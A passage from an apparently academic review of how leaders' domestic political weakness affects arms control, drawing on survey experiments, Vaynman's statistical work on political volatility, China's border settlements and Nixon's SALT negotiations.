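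Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the United States, they punished both kinds of president, but doves more heavily. If China responded with friendship, the hawk gained support but the dove still lost it. This limits the argument that leaders gamble on agreements to stay in office. A hawk in trouble can gain support this way, but a dove loses support whether or not the gesture works and so has no reason to gamble.

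That conclusion may be too pessimistic for treaties, because a treaty gives voters something in return as soon as it is signed, whereas Richards made a concession before China had promised anything.

In *The domestic consequences of international over-cooperation*, Davies and Johns (2016) asked the British public to judge a government that had dealt with an emerging nuclear power, believed to threaten Britain, by either offering an inducement or taking a harder line. Successful policies were generally more popular than unsuccessful ones, but respondents were more sympathetic to a failed hard line than to a failed inducement. Davies and Johns believe this helps explain why governments avoid inducements. Of all these scenarios, theirs is the closest to arms control, because the dispute is about an adversary's weapons. Their results suggest that an insecure leader who expects to fail may prefer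 a hard line, even if an inducement has a better chance of success.

### Party loyalty and the opposition's endorsement

Outside experiments, voters know their president's party but don't get a one-line description of the president's outlook, and party is a weaker cue. In October 2008, Trager and Vavreck told 2,500 registered voters about a foreign government that massed troops on a smaller neighbour's border. Some read that the president stayed out and the neighbour fell. Americans see Republicans as the more hawkish party, so a Republican should have received more credit for restraint. But 34% approved of the Republican and 37% of the Democrat, a difference too small to be meaningful.

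Party loyalty far outweighed the other factors. Among Democratic respondents, 56% approved of a Democratic president who stayed out and only 17% approved of a Republican who did the same. As the theory predicts, 65% of independents disapproved when the Democrat stayed out, compared with 23% when the Republican did. But only 47 independents read either version, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 68 points. This is frustrating because a president who needs to recover support has to find most of it outside his own party, where the evidence is thinnest.

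The same experiment suggests that a dove may be under pressure to look tough. Some respondents read that the president fought a year-long war, lost more than 4,000 American troops and failed to free the neighbour. A Democrat who did this had 47% approval, 10 points more than one who stayed out. A Republican had 34% approval in both cases.

Endorsements from the other party can help a dove. In a larger experiment in 2006, with 10,400 people, support from Republicans in Congress added 9 points to approval of a Democratic president who stayed out, while support from Democrats in Congress added only 2 points for a Republican. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, apply a similar argument to arms control. They accept that dovish presidents lack credibility when they propose arms reductions, but argue that endorsements from informed legislators can make up for it. Those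 legislators know their endorsement is valuable and can ask for a side payment. A dove who has lost popularity needs the endorsement more and has less to offer for it.

### How the other country's public sees the same gesture

An agreement also needs a partner, and the qualities that reassure voters at home may worry people abroad. In spring 2021, Mattes and Weeks reversed the roles in their experiment, asking Americans whether the United States should close military bases in the Arctic after a Russian leader announced that he was closing some of his. The story described him as a hawk or a dove, and he closed either one base or most of them. In one version, read by 2,186 people, the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic, with nine bases to Russia's seven. In the other, read by 2,389, Russia had nine and the United States seven.

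| Local balance before the gesture | Russia's gesture | Respondents who would close US bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States stronger | Closes 1 of 7 bases | 37% | 16 points |
| United States stronger | Closes 5 of 7 bases | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia stronger | Closes 1 of 9 bases | 18% | 3 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Russia stronger | Closes 7 of 9 bases | 44% | 6 points |

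Americans were about 31 points more likely to believe that the Russian leader wanted peace if he was a dove rather than a hawk. Closing most of the bases narrowed this gap only to 28 points. But when Russia was ahead, closing seven bases instead of one raised support by 26 points, far more than the leader's being a dove did.

A hawk therefore has an easier time with his own public but a harder time with the adversary's. Mattes and Weeks suggest that the best pairing may be a hawk in the country where opposition to peace is strong and a dove in the country where it is weak, with Reagan and Gorbachev as a possible example. The experiments surveyed ordinary Americans, though. Respondents who resembled political elites in age, education and interest in politics reacted in much the same way, but foreign ministries have intelligence reports that survey respondents don't see.

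### Whether voters punish broken promises

For a treaty partner, what the leader does later, when tempted to cheat or withdraw, is more important. Experiments on how voters respond to broken commitments began with threats. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, gave the first direct evidence that leaders lose support when they threaten another country and then back down. The loss was greater once fighting had begun, but adding a display of force to a verbal threat did not increase it, which cast doubt on the idea that leaders can raise the stakes step by step before a war.

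Trager and Vavreck found that presidents lose more approval for backing down when their threats are more specific. In their 2006 experiment, 40% approved of a president who said from the start that he would stay out when one country invaded a smaller one. Approval was 25% if he said the United States would not tolerate the invasion and then did nothing, and 16% if he said the US military would protect the smaller country and then did nothing. In 2008, 24% approved of a president who backed down from the more specific commitment, compared with 40% for one who kept it and lost the war. Explaining afterwards that force was not in the national interest did not reduce the loss of approval.

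Later work has made it doubtful that these figures imply a heavy penalty for breaking a treaty, even though a treaty is a very specific commitment. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) point out that some people dislike a leader for threatening force at all, whether or not he carries out the threat. Traditional experiments compare a president who stays out with one who threatens and retreats, which counts that dislike as a penalty for inconsistency. They may therefore overestimate how much people care about consistency. Kertzer and Brutger add that the penalty varies considerably with the leader's constituency.

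*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* raises a more damaging objection. A president who threatens and backs down also fails to get the result people wanted, and so looks incompetent. The stories in the earlier experiments varied whether the president kept his word, but they also changed how respondents expected events to turn out. When the researchers separated these effects, perceived incompetence accounted for most of the lost support.

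If that is right, a leader who abandons an arms treaty may face little punishment at home as long as nothing visibly goes wrong. The damage from leaving a treaty, such as an adversary's new missiles, can take years to appear, and by then someone else may be in office. The penalty itself seems robust, even if the objection raises doubts about what it consists of. Researchers have since repeated an audience-cost experiment in seven democracies, including Brazil, India and Japan, along with three other well-known experiments on foreign policy. The results held up, with an exception in one country.

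No participants in these experiments judged a president who broke an arms agreement. The closest evidence is the finding that voters punish leaders less for breaking a promise of restraint than for abandoning a threat.

### The experiment that is missing

These experiments also don't vary the leader's own political position, including how popular he is, whether he faces a scandal and how long he has left in office. The 2021 experiments deliberately held time in office constant, so both the American and the Russian leader had always taken office two years earlier. Trager and Vavreck ran their 2008 experiment when George W. Bush's approval was at its lowest, and its results followed the same pattern as those from 2006. But the president in the story was imaginary, and respondents had no reason to think that he was unpopular too.

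In the closest experiment, *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, Myrick and Wang made American politics look more polarised to respondents in China and measured how this changed their views of Chinese foreign policy. But polarisation is not the same as a leader's political weakness, since a divided country can have a secure president and a united one can be about to replace its leader. Outside the survey literature, McManus finds in *Statements of Resolve* that adversaries consider a president's popularity when judging whether to believe his statements.

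A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Respondents would read about a president who either signs or declines to sign a treaty with Russia to cut long-range missiles. The story would describe the president as a hawk or a dove, with an approval rating of 58%, 34% after a recession, or 34% after a bribery scandal. Recession and scandal need separate versions because people may think that a president in a recession wants to save money, and that one in a scandal wants to distract the public. Half the respondents would read that the president could run again, and half that he would leave office within ten months.

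The researchers would have to ask about the treaty separately from the president, because someone who despises a president for taking bribes may still want the Senate to approve his treaty. They should also ask respondents why they think the president signed and whether they expect the next president to keep to the treaty.

Such a study needs a large sample. Comparing one kind of presidential weakness with strength would take about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the effect of signing, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. By the same standard, testing whether weakness matters 10 points more for doves than for hawks would take about 12,500 people, ten times the sample in the Richards experiment but not far above the 2006 sample of 10,400.

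A second version should go to respondents in the partner country, who would say whether their government should accept the terms, ask for more or wait for the next president. To learn about leaders' choices, researchers would have to put the scenario to people who make such decisions. *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, a precedent for this, describes an experimental survey of 95 high-level policy elites, who considered whether to cooperate when their own government would probably default. A president who doubts that he can get a treaty ratified is in a similar position.

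### A weak hawk and a weak dove

Until someone runs that experiment, the existing results support only cautious inferences. A hawk in political trouble would probably keep some of his advantage. If a scandal made voters suspicious enough to halve the 23-point advantage, a peaceful gesture would raise disapproval of him by about 24 points instead of 12, still less than the 35 points for a dove. But the hawk gained support only when the adversary responded well, so a weak hawk has reason to avoid one-sided gestures and to announce a deal only when the other side is ready to announce its part. A general reputation for toughness helps him, but if he has publicly ruled out the concession he now makes, voters may see him as they saw the president who threatened and then did nothing.

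A weak dove has fewer options. Voters punished the dove even when the gesture succeeded, so a treaty is a poor way for him to recover popularity, and he may be unable to offer the opposition enough to win its endorsement. He would do better with modest measures that attract little attention, or with a treaty that hawks in the legislature have helped to write. He may still want a large agreement because he believes in it, but this evidence suggests that signing it would hurt him politically.

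This reasoning applies to leaders who answer to voters. Goldfien argues that hawks lose their advantage in persuading others when generals or party officials can remove the leader, because these elites often know as much about foreign affairs as he does and don't need to judge a deal by his reputation. A dove in an autocracy can therefore sign agreements that an elected dove would not dare to sign, as long as the elite keeps him in power.

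## What statistical studies of leaders and agreements find

Unlike surveys about hypothetical leaders, statistical studies use the record of real ones, but most examine wars, border disputes or diplomatic relations rather than limits on weapons. The main exception is Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, which combines her catalogue of agreements with data on political upheaval in the countries that might have signed them. She finds that domestic turmoil makes agreements more likely, though her explanation doesn't require the leader facing it to become more willing to sign.

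### Why an adversary's troubles can lead to a deal

Vaynman argues that uncertainty about an adversary, which political scientists usually treat as a cause of conflict, can also make arms control possible. She focuses on uncertainty caused by political volatility, meaning a significant change in a state's politics that might alter its foreign policy, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protest. Foreign governments become less sure what to expect, and often don't know whether the change is for the better.

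She divides states into those with a strong incentive to violate an agreement and those with a weak one. An adversary can't see which kind it faces and has to estimate the odds. An estimate of 10% or 90% is confident, while 50% means complete uncertainty. Volatility pushes the estimate from either end towards the middle, so a government that distrusted its rival still does on balance, but less confidently.

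States that trust each other can often show restraint without a treaty and avoid the burden of monitoring. When one of them goes through an upheaval, the other wants a written agreement with some exchange of information, which Vaynman calls hedging. States that expect each other to cheat sign no agreement, but when that expectation weakens, a deal with intrusive monitoring becomes worth trying, which she calls risking.

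An example with invented numbers shows why hedging and risking lead to different treaties. Suppose country B is considering mutual restraint with country A and values continued competition at 0. An informal understanding is worth 10 to B if A keeps to it and −20 if A cheats. A written agreement in which each side reports on its own forces is worth 8 if A complies and −10 if A cheats, because reporting is a burden but makes cheating easier to spot. An agreement with on-site inspections is worth 3 or −1. Inspections limit the damage from cheating, but they are expensive and show A's inspectors where B is vulnerable.

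| B's estimate that A would cheat | Informal understanding | Written, light monitoring | Written, intrusive monitoring | B's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 6.2 | 2.6 | Informal understanding |
| 30% | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | Light monitoring |
| 70% | −11.0 | −4.6 | 0.2 | Intrusive monitoring |
| 90% | −17.0 | −8.2 | −0.6 | No agreement |

If B's estimate rises from 10% to 30%, B replaces the informal understanding with a lightly monitored treaty. If it falls from 90% to 70%, B accepts an agreement with inspections instead of none. A fall to 80% would not be enough, because with these numbers inspections are worth having only below 75%.

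The hedging treaty is a sign that relations have got worse. B expected a benefit of 7 from the informal understanding and expects only 2.6 from the treaty, yet a researcher who counts signatures would record progress. The risking treaty is a real improvement, but so small that slightly more burdensome inspections would cancel it. American officials worried about that burden. In February 1988, discussing a possible further treaty with Moscow, Secretary of State George Shultz said the United States would have to weigh the intrusiveness of the inspections it wanted against their effect on its own security.

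B's choices in the table depend only on what B believes about A. The weak leader's own wishes may not have changed since the trouble started. When Soviet advisers wrote in December 1986 that Reagan was in a serious position at home, they recorded how his weakness looked from Moscow, not how it affected him.

In Vaynman's account, the partner doubts the other state's intentions, whereas in the two-level game it doubts the leader's ability to deliver, and so asks for more or waits. Inspections can help with doubts about intentions, but they can't supply missing votes in a legislature. A single event, such as a lost midterm election, could therefore make a rival less certain that a president is hostile and more worried that he can't get an agreement ratified.

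### How the test works

The data track pairs of states over time, recording whether each pair signed an arms control agreement and how much information the agreement required them to share. The version in Vaynman's 2014 dissertation covers 1816 to 2007. Most pairs sign nothing in most years, and the theory has to explain those years too.

Vaynman takes her measures of volatility from the Cross-National Time-Series archive. The dissertation distinguishes "top down" volatility, a change of chief executive or cabinet, from "bottom up" volatility, which covers demonstrations, riots and strikes. The book estimates what states believed about each other beforehand using positions inferred from their votes in the United Nations. Those votes began in 1946, so the measure can't cover agreements made before then, and a government's position on UN resolutions is at best a rough guide to whether it would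 hide missiles.

A logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, tests whether volatile pairs sign more often than stable ones. A generalised ordered logit ranks the outcomes from no agreement through light monitoring to intrusive monitoring. A multinomial logit repeats the analysis without the ranking, as a check.

Both kinds of volatility raised the likelihood of an agreement after Vaynman controlled for other influences on arms control. The effect of volatility on the type of monitoring depended on the states' earlier relationship, as she had predicted. The dissertation reports the effects on signing as odds ratios, which show how many times greater the odds of an agreement are for volatile pairs of states.

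Agreements are so rare that even a large odds ratio leaves them rare. Suppose one pair in 1,000 signs an agreement in a stable year. If volatility doubles the odds, about two in 1,000 sign in a volatile year. Volatility could therefore have a strong statistical effect and still be a poor predictor of whether a particular upheaval will produce a treaty.

Data on pairs of states can also make results look more certain than they are. A convention among 20 states creates 190 pairs from a single negotiation. Researchers have to correct for this because the pairs are not independent of one another.

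### Volatility and weakness are different things

A new leader counts as volatility under these measures even if he has just won a landslide. A president whose approval stays at 35% all year counts as stable if he keeps the same cabinet and faces no protests. A lame duck also counts as stable until the successor takes over, and losing the legislature doesn't count as volatility unless ministers leave or people protest. The result for demonstrations, riots and strikes is therefore the more relevant one here, because protests on that scale usually mean that a government is in trouble.

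Regime insecurity would also produce that result, and so would an economic crisis that caused both the riots and the wish for a treaty. The finding on monitoring supports Vaynman's explanation, because a ruler's need for money doesn't explain why volatility should lead to light monitoring between friendly states and intrusive monitoring between hostile ones. But hostile states probably insist on inspections whatever their reason for signing. The evidence for her explanation is suggestive, and the evidence that upheaval and agreements go together is firmer.

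Her tests also cover only whether states sign, so they can't show whether volatile states find it harder to ratify or comply. The upheaval that helped bring about a treaty may well continue after leaders sign it.

### Lahore, the Sinai and Tehran

Vaynman also applies the theory to cases outside the US-Soviet rivalry, which show that volatility can take varied forms. In February 1999, nine months after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, their prime ministers met in Lahore and the two governments agreed to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles. She regards this agreement as a hedge. Relations had eased modestly in the 1990s, both countries had since changed leaders, and the agreement relied on notification rather than inspection.

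Of the two leaders who signed the Lahore agreement, only India's Atal Bihari Vajpayee was politically weak. He led a fragile coalition and lost a confidence motion by one vote two months later. Pakistan's Nawaz Sharif had won about two thirds of the seats in the National Assembly in 1997. Within months of the signing, the two armies were fighting at Kargil in Kashmir, so the agreement provides little evidence about whether such deals restrain anyone.

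Vaynman uses the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which limited the forces each could keep in and around the Sinai, as an example of taking a risk after a war. Egyptians had rioted in January 1977 when the government cut food subsidies, and in May Israeli voters brought Begin to power. On her account, such changes made each side less certain about the other. Regime insecurity could also explain the treaty, since Egypt was devoting a large share of its economy to defence. Sadat had signed two agreements with Israel to separate their forces before the riots, which suggests his domestic trouble at most sped up a change he had already begun.

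In Iran, protest and a change of leader had different results. In October 2009, four months after a disputed presidential election set off mass protests, Iranian negotiators tentatively agreed to send most of the country's low-enriched uranium abroad in return for fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad defended the deal, but his domestic rivals attacked it, including Mir Hossein Mousavi, whom he had officially defeated, and Iran backed away. Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in June 2013, and Iran reached an interim nuclear agreement by November.

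Ahmadinejad in 2009 resembles a weak leader who is willing to make a deal but can't deliver it. Rouhani had a new mandate and, for the time being, the supreme leader's backing. Both episodes involve volatility, but they suggest different answers about whether weakness helps.

### Popularity and the cost of conceding

*Presidential Hawkishness, Domestic Popularity, and Diplomatic Normalization* (Kim 2024) is the study that comes closest to measuring a president's standing. It covers normalisation, the restoration of ordinary diplomatic relations with a former adversary. Goldfien's remark that doves may pursue diplomacy when comfortably ahead in the polls is based on this study. On this view, a dove who loses popularity becomes less willing to negotiate.

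Any study of this kind has few presidents to work with, since only 14 held office between 1945 and 2024. A president's approval can change by 40 points in a term, but his reputation as a hawk or a dove rarely changes much. There are also clear exceptions, in which presidents from the more dovish party acted without a comfortable political lead. Bill Clinton restored relations with Vietnam in July 1995, eight months after the Democrats lost both houses of Congress. Barack Obama announced the restoration of relations with Cuba in December 2014, six weeks after they lost the Senate.

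Popularity probably matters more for arms control than for normalisation. A president can recognise a government and open an embassy without asking the Senate to ratify anything. If unpopular doves hesitate to do even that, they should be more reluctant still to spend a year seeking votes for a treaty. Consistent with this, *The Ratification Premium* reports that some arms control advocates have noticed that Democratic presidents, whom they expected to be allies, reduced the US nuclear arsenal less than Republican ones did. But that could have other causes, including the end of the Cold War under a Republican.

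Michael Colaresi's *When Doves Cry* (2004) examines the connection between loss of office and unreciprocated cooperation, in which a leader makes gestures towards a rival that the rival doesn't return. Goldfien summarises this line of research as showing that leaders whom people at home perceive as cooperating too much with a rival are likely to suffer for it. The survey experiments suggested the same, but Colaresi measures whether leaders actually kept their jobs, which approval ratings only approximate.

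If one-sided concessions multiply a leader's risk of losing office, weak leaders have more to fear from them. Suppose a concession raises the risk by half. A secure leader's risk goes from 10% to 15%, and an insecure leader's goes from 40% to 60%, an increase four times as large in percentage points. This is the opposite of what gambling for resurrection predicts, except for a leader who is almost certain to lose office anyway.

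Arms control treaties are reciprocal, so the penalty for one-sided concessions applies mainly before signature or after it. Before signature, a leader may have to stop a weapons test or withdraw some troops to get talks going. After signature, the partner may cheat. A weak leader may therefore lose an agreement by refusing to move first.

The penalty in the historical data may also be smaller than the one leaders face, because those who expect severe punishment don't make the concession and so never appear among the leaders who were punished.

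### How leaders expect to lose office

Chiozza and Goemans earlier found that insecure leaders start fewer crises than secure ones, but they treated all ways of losing office alike. Their later work separates regular removal, such as an election defeat, from forcible removal by a coup or a revolt. Leaders who expect to leave in the regular way have little to gain from a conflict and much to lose, while the reverse holds for leaders who expect to be overthrown and then face prison, exile or death.

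An unpopular prime minister and a dictator who fears his generals may therefore react to weakness in opposite ways. The work also suggests that averages can mislead, since insecurity could appear to bring peace in a sample of elected leaders and conflict in a sample of dictators.

Its bearing on arms control is limited, because an unpopular president might neither threaten Moscow nor negotiate with it.

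Lame ducks cannot be re-elected, so their behaviour helps show how the prospect of re-election affects leaders. Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi tested their model of re-election and war with data on 177 countries from 1816 to 2001. Democracies fought each other less often than other pairs of countries, but strict term limits removed this difference. Where leaders could serve two terms, conflicts were more likely during the second.

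This result counts against the idea that leaders who face no further election generally turn to peacemaking. It is weaker evidence about arms control between adversaries, because it concerns relations between democracies, and nuclear treaties usually involve at least one autocracy. A lame-duck president might also become more willing to use force against one country while seeking a treaty with another.

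The American record is too short to separate the effects of low approval, scandal, a hostile Congress and an approaching departure from office. Seven presidents have won a second term since the Twenty-second Amendment, which limits presidents to two elected terms, took effect in 1951. Washington and Moscow concluded ten main agreements limiting nuclear weapons or nuclear tests between 1972 and 2010.

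There is also a theoretical reason to expect no consistent effect across leaders. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2016), in *Reelection and Renegotiation*, model talks in which one government may lose an election before negotiations end, and any agreement reached by then becomes the starting point for the next government. The threat of replacement can make an early agreement more likely or cause the talks to fail, depending on what the governments and voters want. If half of lame-duck leaders reach agreements sooner and the other half fail to reach any, a regression will show little or no average effect of being a lame duck.

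### China's compromises over territory

The strongest evidence that domestic weakness makes leaders more willing to compromise comes from disputes over land. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), Fravel examined China's 23 territorial disputes since 1949. China offered concessions in 17 of them and usually settled for less than half of the contested land. Fravel attributes many of these concessions to unrest at home, particularly in frontier regions.

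The timing of China's border settlements supports the view that domestic insecurity made its leaders more willing to compromise over remote mountain territory. After a revolt in Tibet in 1959 and the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, China settled its borders with Burma, Nepal, Mongolia, Pakistan and Afghanistan within about four years. After the Tiananmen protests of 1989 and unrest in Xinjiang the next year, it reached border agreements with the Soviet Union, Laos and Kazakhstan. China didn't make similar offers over Taiwan, where a concession would have damaged the Communist Party's claim to rule.

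The same pressures didn't always produce compromise. China offered India a deal in 1960, but India declined, and the two countries went to war in October 1962. A government that can't secure its border through negotiation may use force. Fravel's evidence also comes only from China, which makes the comparison over time cleaner but leaves open how far other autocracies behave the same way.

China's weapons policy during the famine and its aftermath shows why the argument is hard to apply to arms control. China continued to develop nuclear weapons throughout, denounced the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and tested its first bomb in October 1964. Its leaders were giving up territory to calm their borders, but they evidently thought that the bomb made them safer and accepted the expense.

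Agreements on conventional forces are a better match. In 1996 China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed to restrict military activity near their common borders, and in 1997 they agreed to limit the troops stationed there. Fear of separatism in Xinjiang gave Beijing a reason to want cooperative neighbours. The Soviet collapse had also made those neighbours much less threatening, so it's hard to say how much domestic insecurity contributed to the agreements.

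It is also much easier to see whether a neighbour has crossed a marked border than whether it is hiding missiles. Instability that makes a government more willing to give up land may therefore make its promises about weapons harder to believe.

### Whether the findings conflict

Taken at face value, these studies disagree. Vaynman finds that turmoil increases the number of agreements, and Fravel finds that it makes China more accommodating. But the research on popularity and on unreciprocated cooperation implies that weak leaders, especially doves, should be less willing to cooperate. Statistical work on trade also finds that governments facing unstable preferences at home sign fewer preferential trade agreements. Their negotiators can't judge what the country will accept when it has to approve the deal.

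Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. An agreement needs two willing governments, and domestic trouble in one can affect the willingness of each differently. Suppose that in a stable year a leader has a 40% chance of being willing to sign, the foreign partner has a 5% chance, and the two decisions are independent. The chance of an agreement is then 2%. If turmoil cuts the leader's chance of being willing to 20% and raises the partner's to 15%, the chance of an agreement rises to 3%, even though the leader is only half as likely to be willing.

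The example also explains how trade could differ from arms control. Trading partners seldom start out 90% sure that the other side will cheat, so turmoil can do less to reduce suspicion, and its main effect is to make a deal harder to get approved at home. Between enemies, suspicion is usually the bigger obstacle, so making the partner slightly less sure that the other side will cheat may help an agreement more than the leader's weakness hurts it.

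Regime type accounts for some of the remaining differences. The leaders Fravel studied didn't answer to voters, whereas the presidents Kim studied did. Goldfien's two main cases, the end of the Cold War and the Egyptian-Israeli peace, each paired an elected hawk with an autocratic dove, the combination his theory favours. If weakness has opposite effects in democracies and autocracies, a study that pools them could find no effect.

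Fravel's findings are harder to reconcile with those of Chiozza and Goemans on forcible removal. In both, the government faces a threat from rebels or plotters, but it compromises in Fravel's account and fights in Chiozza and Goemans's. One possible explanation is that rulers respond differently to a threat to the regime's control of a distant province than to a threat to their own lives. Another is that China could make concessions without losing much, and a ruler who could not might choose differently.

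Data on signatures alone can't separate a leader's willingness from the partner's. Separating them requires a record of who proposed talks, what each side offered and what it refused, including in years when the talks produced no agreement. Large datasets rarely contain this information, but American and Soviet government archives do for a small number of leaders.

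## Nixon and SALT, 1969 to 1974

The American archives are especially full for Richard Nixon, who secretly taped his conversations. He is a useful case because he negotiated with the same Soviet leader, over much the same weapons, under two kinds of domestic weakness. In his first term he lacked reliable support in Congress and expected a hard fight for re-election. By the summer of 1974 he was close to losing office through impeachment.

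The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, began in Helsinki in November 1969. They covered long-range nuclear missiles and the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems designed to shoot them down. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, known together as SALT I. The ABM Treaty limited each country to two defensive sites, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Nixon returned to Moscow in June 1974 hoping for a further agreement on missiles but did not reach one.

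### A tied vote on missile defence

Nixon wanted missile defence. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes how Nixon courted conservative voters in 1968 by promising to restore American nuclear superiority. In March 1969 his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites across the country. That August the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie.

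Paul Nitze thought the campaign against the Safeguard missile defense system drew mainly on disenchantment with the Vietnam War, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a study of his career. Nitze, a veteran Democratic official, lobbied for Safeguard and then represented the Defense Department in the SALT delegation.

Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had wanted any agreement with Moscow to leave room for all 12 sites. By the autumn of 1969 they no longer expected Congress to pay for them, so they began to favour a strict limit on both countries. From then on, their aims for the talks changed whenever they revised their estimate of what Congress would fund.

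| Period | What Laird and Packard expected Congress to fund | What they wanted from SALT |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1969 | Safeguard in full | Room for 12 American sites |
| Autumn 1969 to spring 1970 | Two sites | A low limit for both sides |
| 1971 | Four sites, all protecting missile fields | Four American sites to one Soviet site |

In April 1970 the American delegation proposed one or two missile defense sites each, and the Soviets immediately accepted in principle. Then a Senate debate that summer suggested that Congress might fund more sites if they defended only missile fields in the Midwest. Laird and Packard regretted the offer, and the delegations spent most of a year arguing over the new American demand before settling on equal numbers.

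Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviets would build 12 sites without a treaty. If Congress would also pay for 12, a treaty allowing two each leaves the balance unchanged but limits a technology in which the United States expected to do better than the Soviets. If Congress would pay for only two, the same treaty saves the United States from falling ten sites behind. A hawk could therefore reject the treaty in the first case and sign it in the second without changing his mind about missile defence. In Putnam's terms, Congress had raised the cost of no agreement.

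### Retreat or competitive strategy?

*The Double Game*, by the historian James Cameron, centres on domestic political pressure. It draws on declassified conversations to trace how the United States went from nuclear superiority in the early 1960s to parity in 1972 (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon all struggled to reconcile their private beliefs about the arms race with what the public would support. Nixon privately wanted superiority, and Cameron argues that he accepted the ABM Treaty because Congress would not fund the system he preferred.

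Maurer (2022), in *Competitive arms control*, credits the Americans with more initiative. He uses newly opened archives to argue that a central purpose of the talks was to steer the nuclear competition towards areas where the United States had the advantage.

Several terms of the ABM Treaty support his argument. The treaty let each country keep testing ABM systems at specified ranges and researching more advanced ones. A total ban would have been easier to verify, but officials who wanted to preserve the American programme preferred to accept a higher risk of Soviet cheating. They also insisted on a clause that allowed either country to withdraw if its "supreme interests" required it. The Soviet delegation and many American officials thought the clause unnecessary. George W. Bush's administration later used the clause to leave the treaty, once the technology had improved and domestic opposition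 had weakened.

But much of this evidence concerns Laird, Packard and their allies, and Nixon didn't always agree with them. Their last proposal would have allowed thousands of American interceptors around missile silos while the Soviets kept a single site at Moscow. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger rejected it because they thought the Soviets would accept only equality on ABMs. Kissinger's own aims were mixed, and in May 1969 he told Nixon that an agreement might preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

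Cameron and Maurer disagree about whether the ABM Treaty was a retreat or a way to gain time, but both accounts imply that the administration would have been less willing to sign if the Senate had been willing to pay for 12 sites. Nixon's lack of control over Congress was therefore a cause of the treaty. Some officials, including Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who led the SALT delegation, wanted strict limits anyway because they thought missile defences would upset the nuclear balance.

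### What the weakness cost

The Soviets could also follow votes in the Senate. In December 1970 they proposed an agreement on ABMs alone, which would have left them free to continue building offensive missiles. If Congress was going to stop Safeguard anyway, Moscow had little reason to make concessions to limit it. Nixon understood this, and in early 1971 he told leading senators that opposing Safeguard would undercut his position in the talks.

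Nixon got his way on the main point, because the Soviets eventually agreed to freeze their offensive missiles in the same package. The freeze left them with about 40% more missile launchers than the United States. The imbalance was smaller than that figure suggests, because the Americans had stopped adding launchers and were instead fitting their missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads that could each hit a different target. The Soviets had not yet begun to test MIRVs.

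Nitze thought the administration had settled for too little because it wanted a deal before the 1972 election. A Wilson Center working paper, *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations*, calls SALT I an imperfect agreement that spurred the arms race and led to a large build-up of weapons. The agreement froze launchers but did not stop either side from adding warheads.

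### The election and the tapes

Nixon had opposed an early summit with Moscow, preferring to wait until there was a substantial agreement to sign. He changed his mind in the spring of 1970, when he sent troops into Cambodia and his popularity fell sharply. According to the State Department's *U.S. Soviet Summits, 1972-1979* (1985), an internal history, Kissinger recalled that Nixon hoped to silence antiwar protesters with "a dramatic peace move". Kissinger sounded out the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who stalled through the spring and summer, asking for progress on the Middle East, European security and other matters first. Nixon thought the Soviets were asking too much, and the summit did not take place for another two years.

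This is a fairly clear example of a president seeking a summit because he was unpopular. The Soviets responded by asking for more, so a list of agreements may not show this motive. But the evidence depends heavily on Kissinger's memoirs. The department's historians had not seen Nixon's presidential papers, and Kissinger had reason to portray himself as the steadier of the two.

The tapes are better evidence for 1971. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* identifies about 100 conversations on SALT between February and May of that year. Nixon often mentioned how much political credit John F. Kennedy had won with the 1963 nuclear test ban, which he and Kissinger thought had little strategic importance. He wanted an answer to Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely opponent in 1972, who had said the talks were going nowhere. He also worried that Rogers and Smith would get the credit for an agreement.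 On public relations, he said "we can use something like this at this time", but added that he would not do anything wrong to get it.

Nixon's comments on SALT depended partly on whom he was talking to. He suggested to Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, that the opening to China, a summit or progress on Vietnam might be worth more politically than SALT. He then told H. R. Haldeman, the White House chief of staff, that he had played SALT down on purpose and that it was "enormously important".

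Nixon's decisions suggest that he wanted more than a signing ceremony. He could have signed an ABM agreement fairly soon by accepting the Soviet proposal, but he refused, and in late May 1971 he and Kissinger agreed that they could not accept an ABM-only agreement even at a summit. He was less strict about details. Kissinger asked the Soviets to write in a letter to Nixon that the two agreements would be concluded "simultaneously", but Dobrynin could not promise that wording, and Nixon settled for assurances. Kissinger also failed to press for the inclusion of missile-launching submarines, and correcting this took considerable further negotiation. The election seems to have hurried the two men more than it changed what they would accept.

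On 20 May 1971 Nixon announced on all three television networks that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to negotiate limits on ABMs and offensive missiles together. The day before, the Senate had rejected a proposal to halve the number of American troops in Europe. News of the agreement might have helped Nixon defeat the proposal, but he had kept the agreement secret from the Senate. Garrity and Mahan think he wanted to preserve the drama of the announcement and probably also feared that the deal would collapse at the last minute.

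If Nixon hoped the announcement would help him in November 1972, its effect on public opinion had to last almost 18 months. Kissinger had expected a summit in the autumn of 1971, but it was delayed until May 1972, which was better timing for the election.

### Signing from strength

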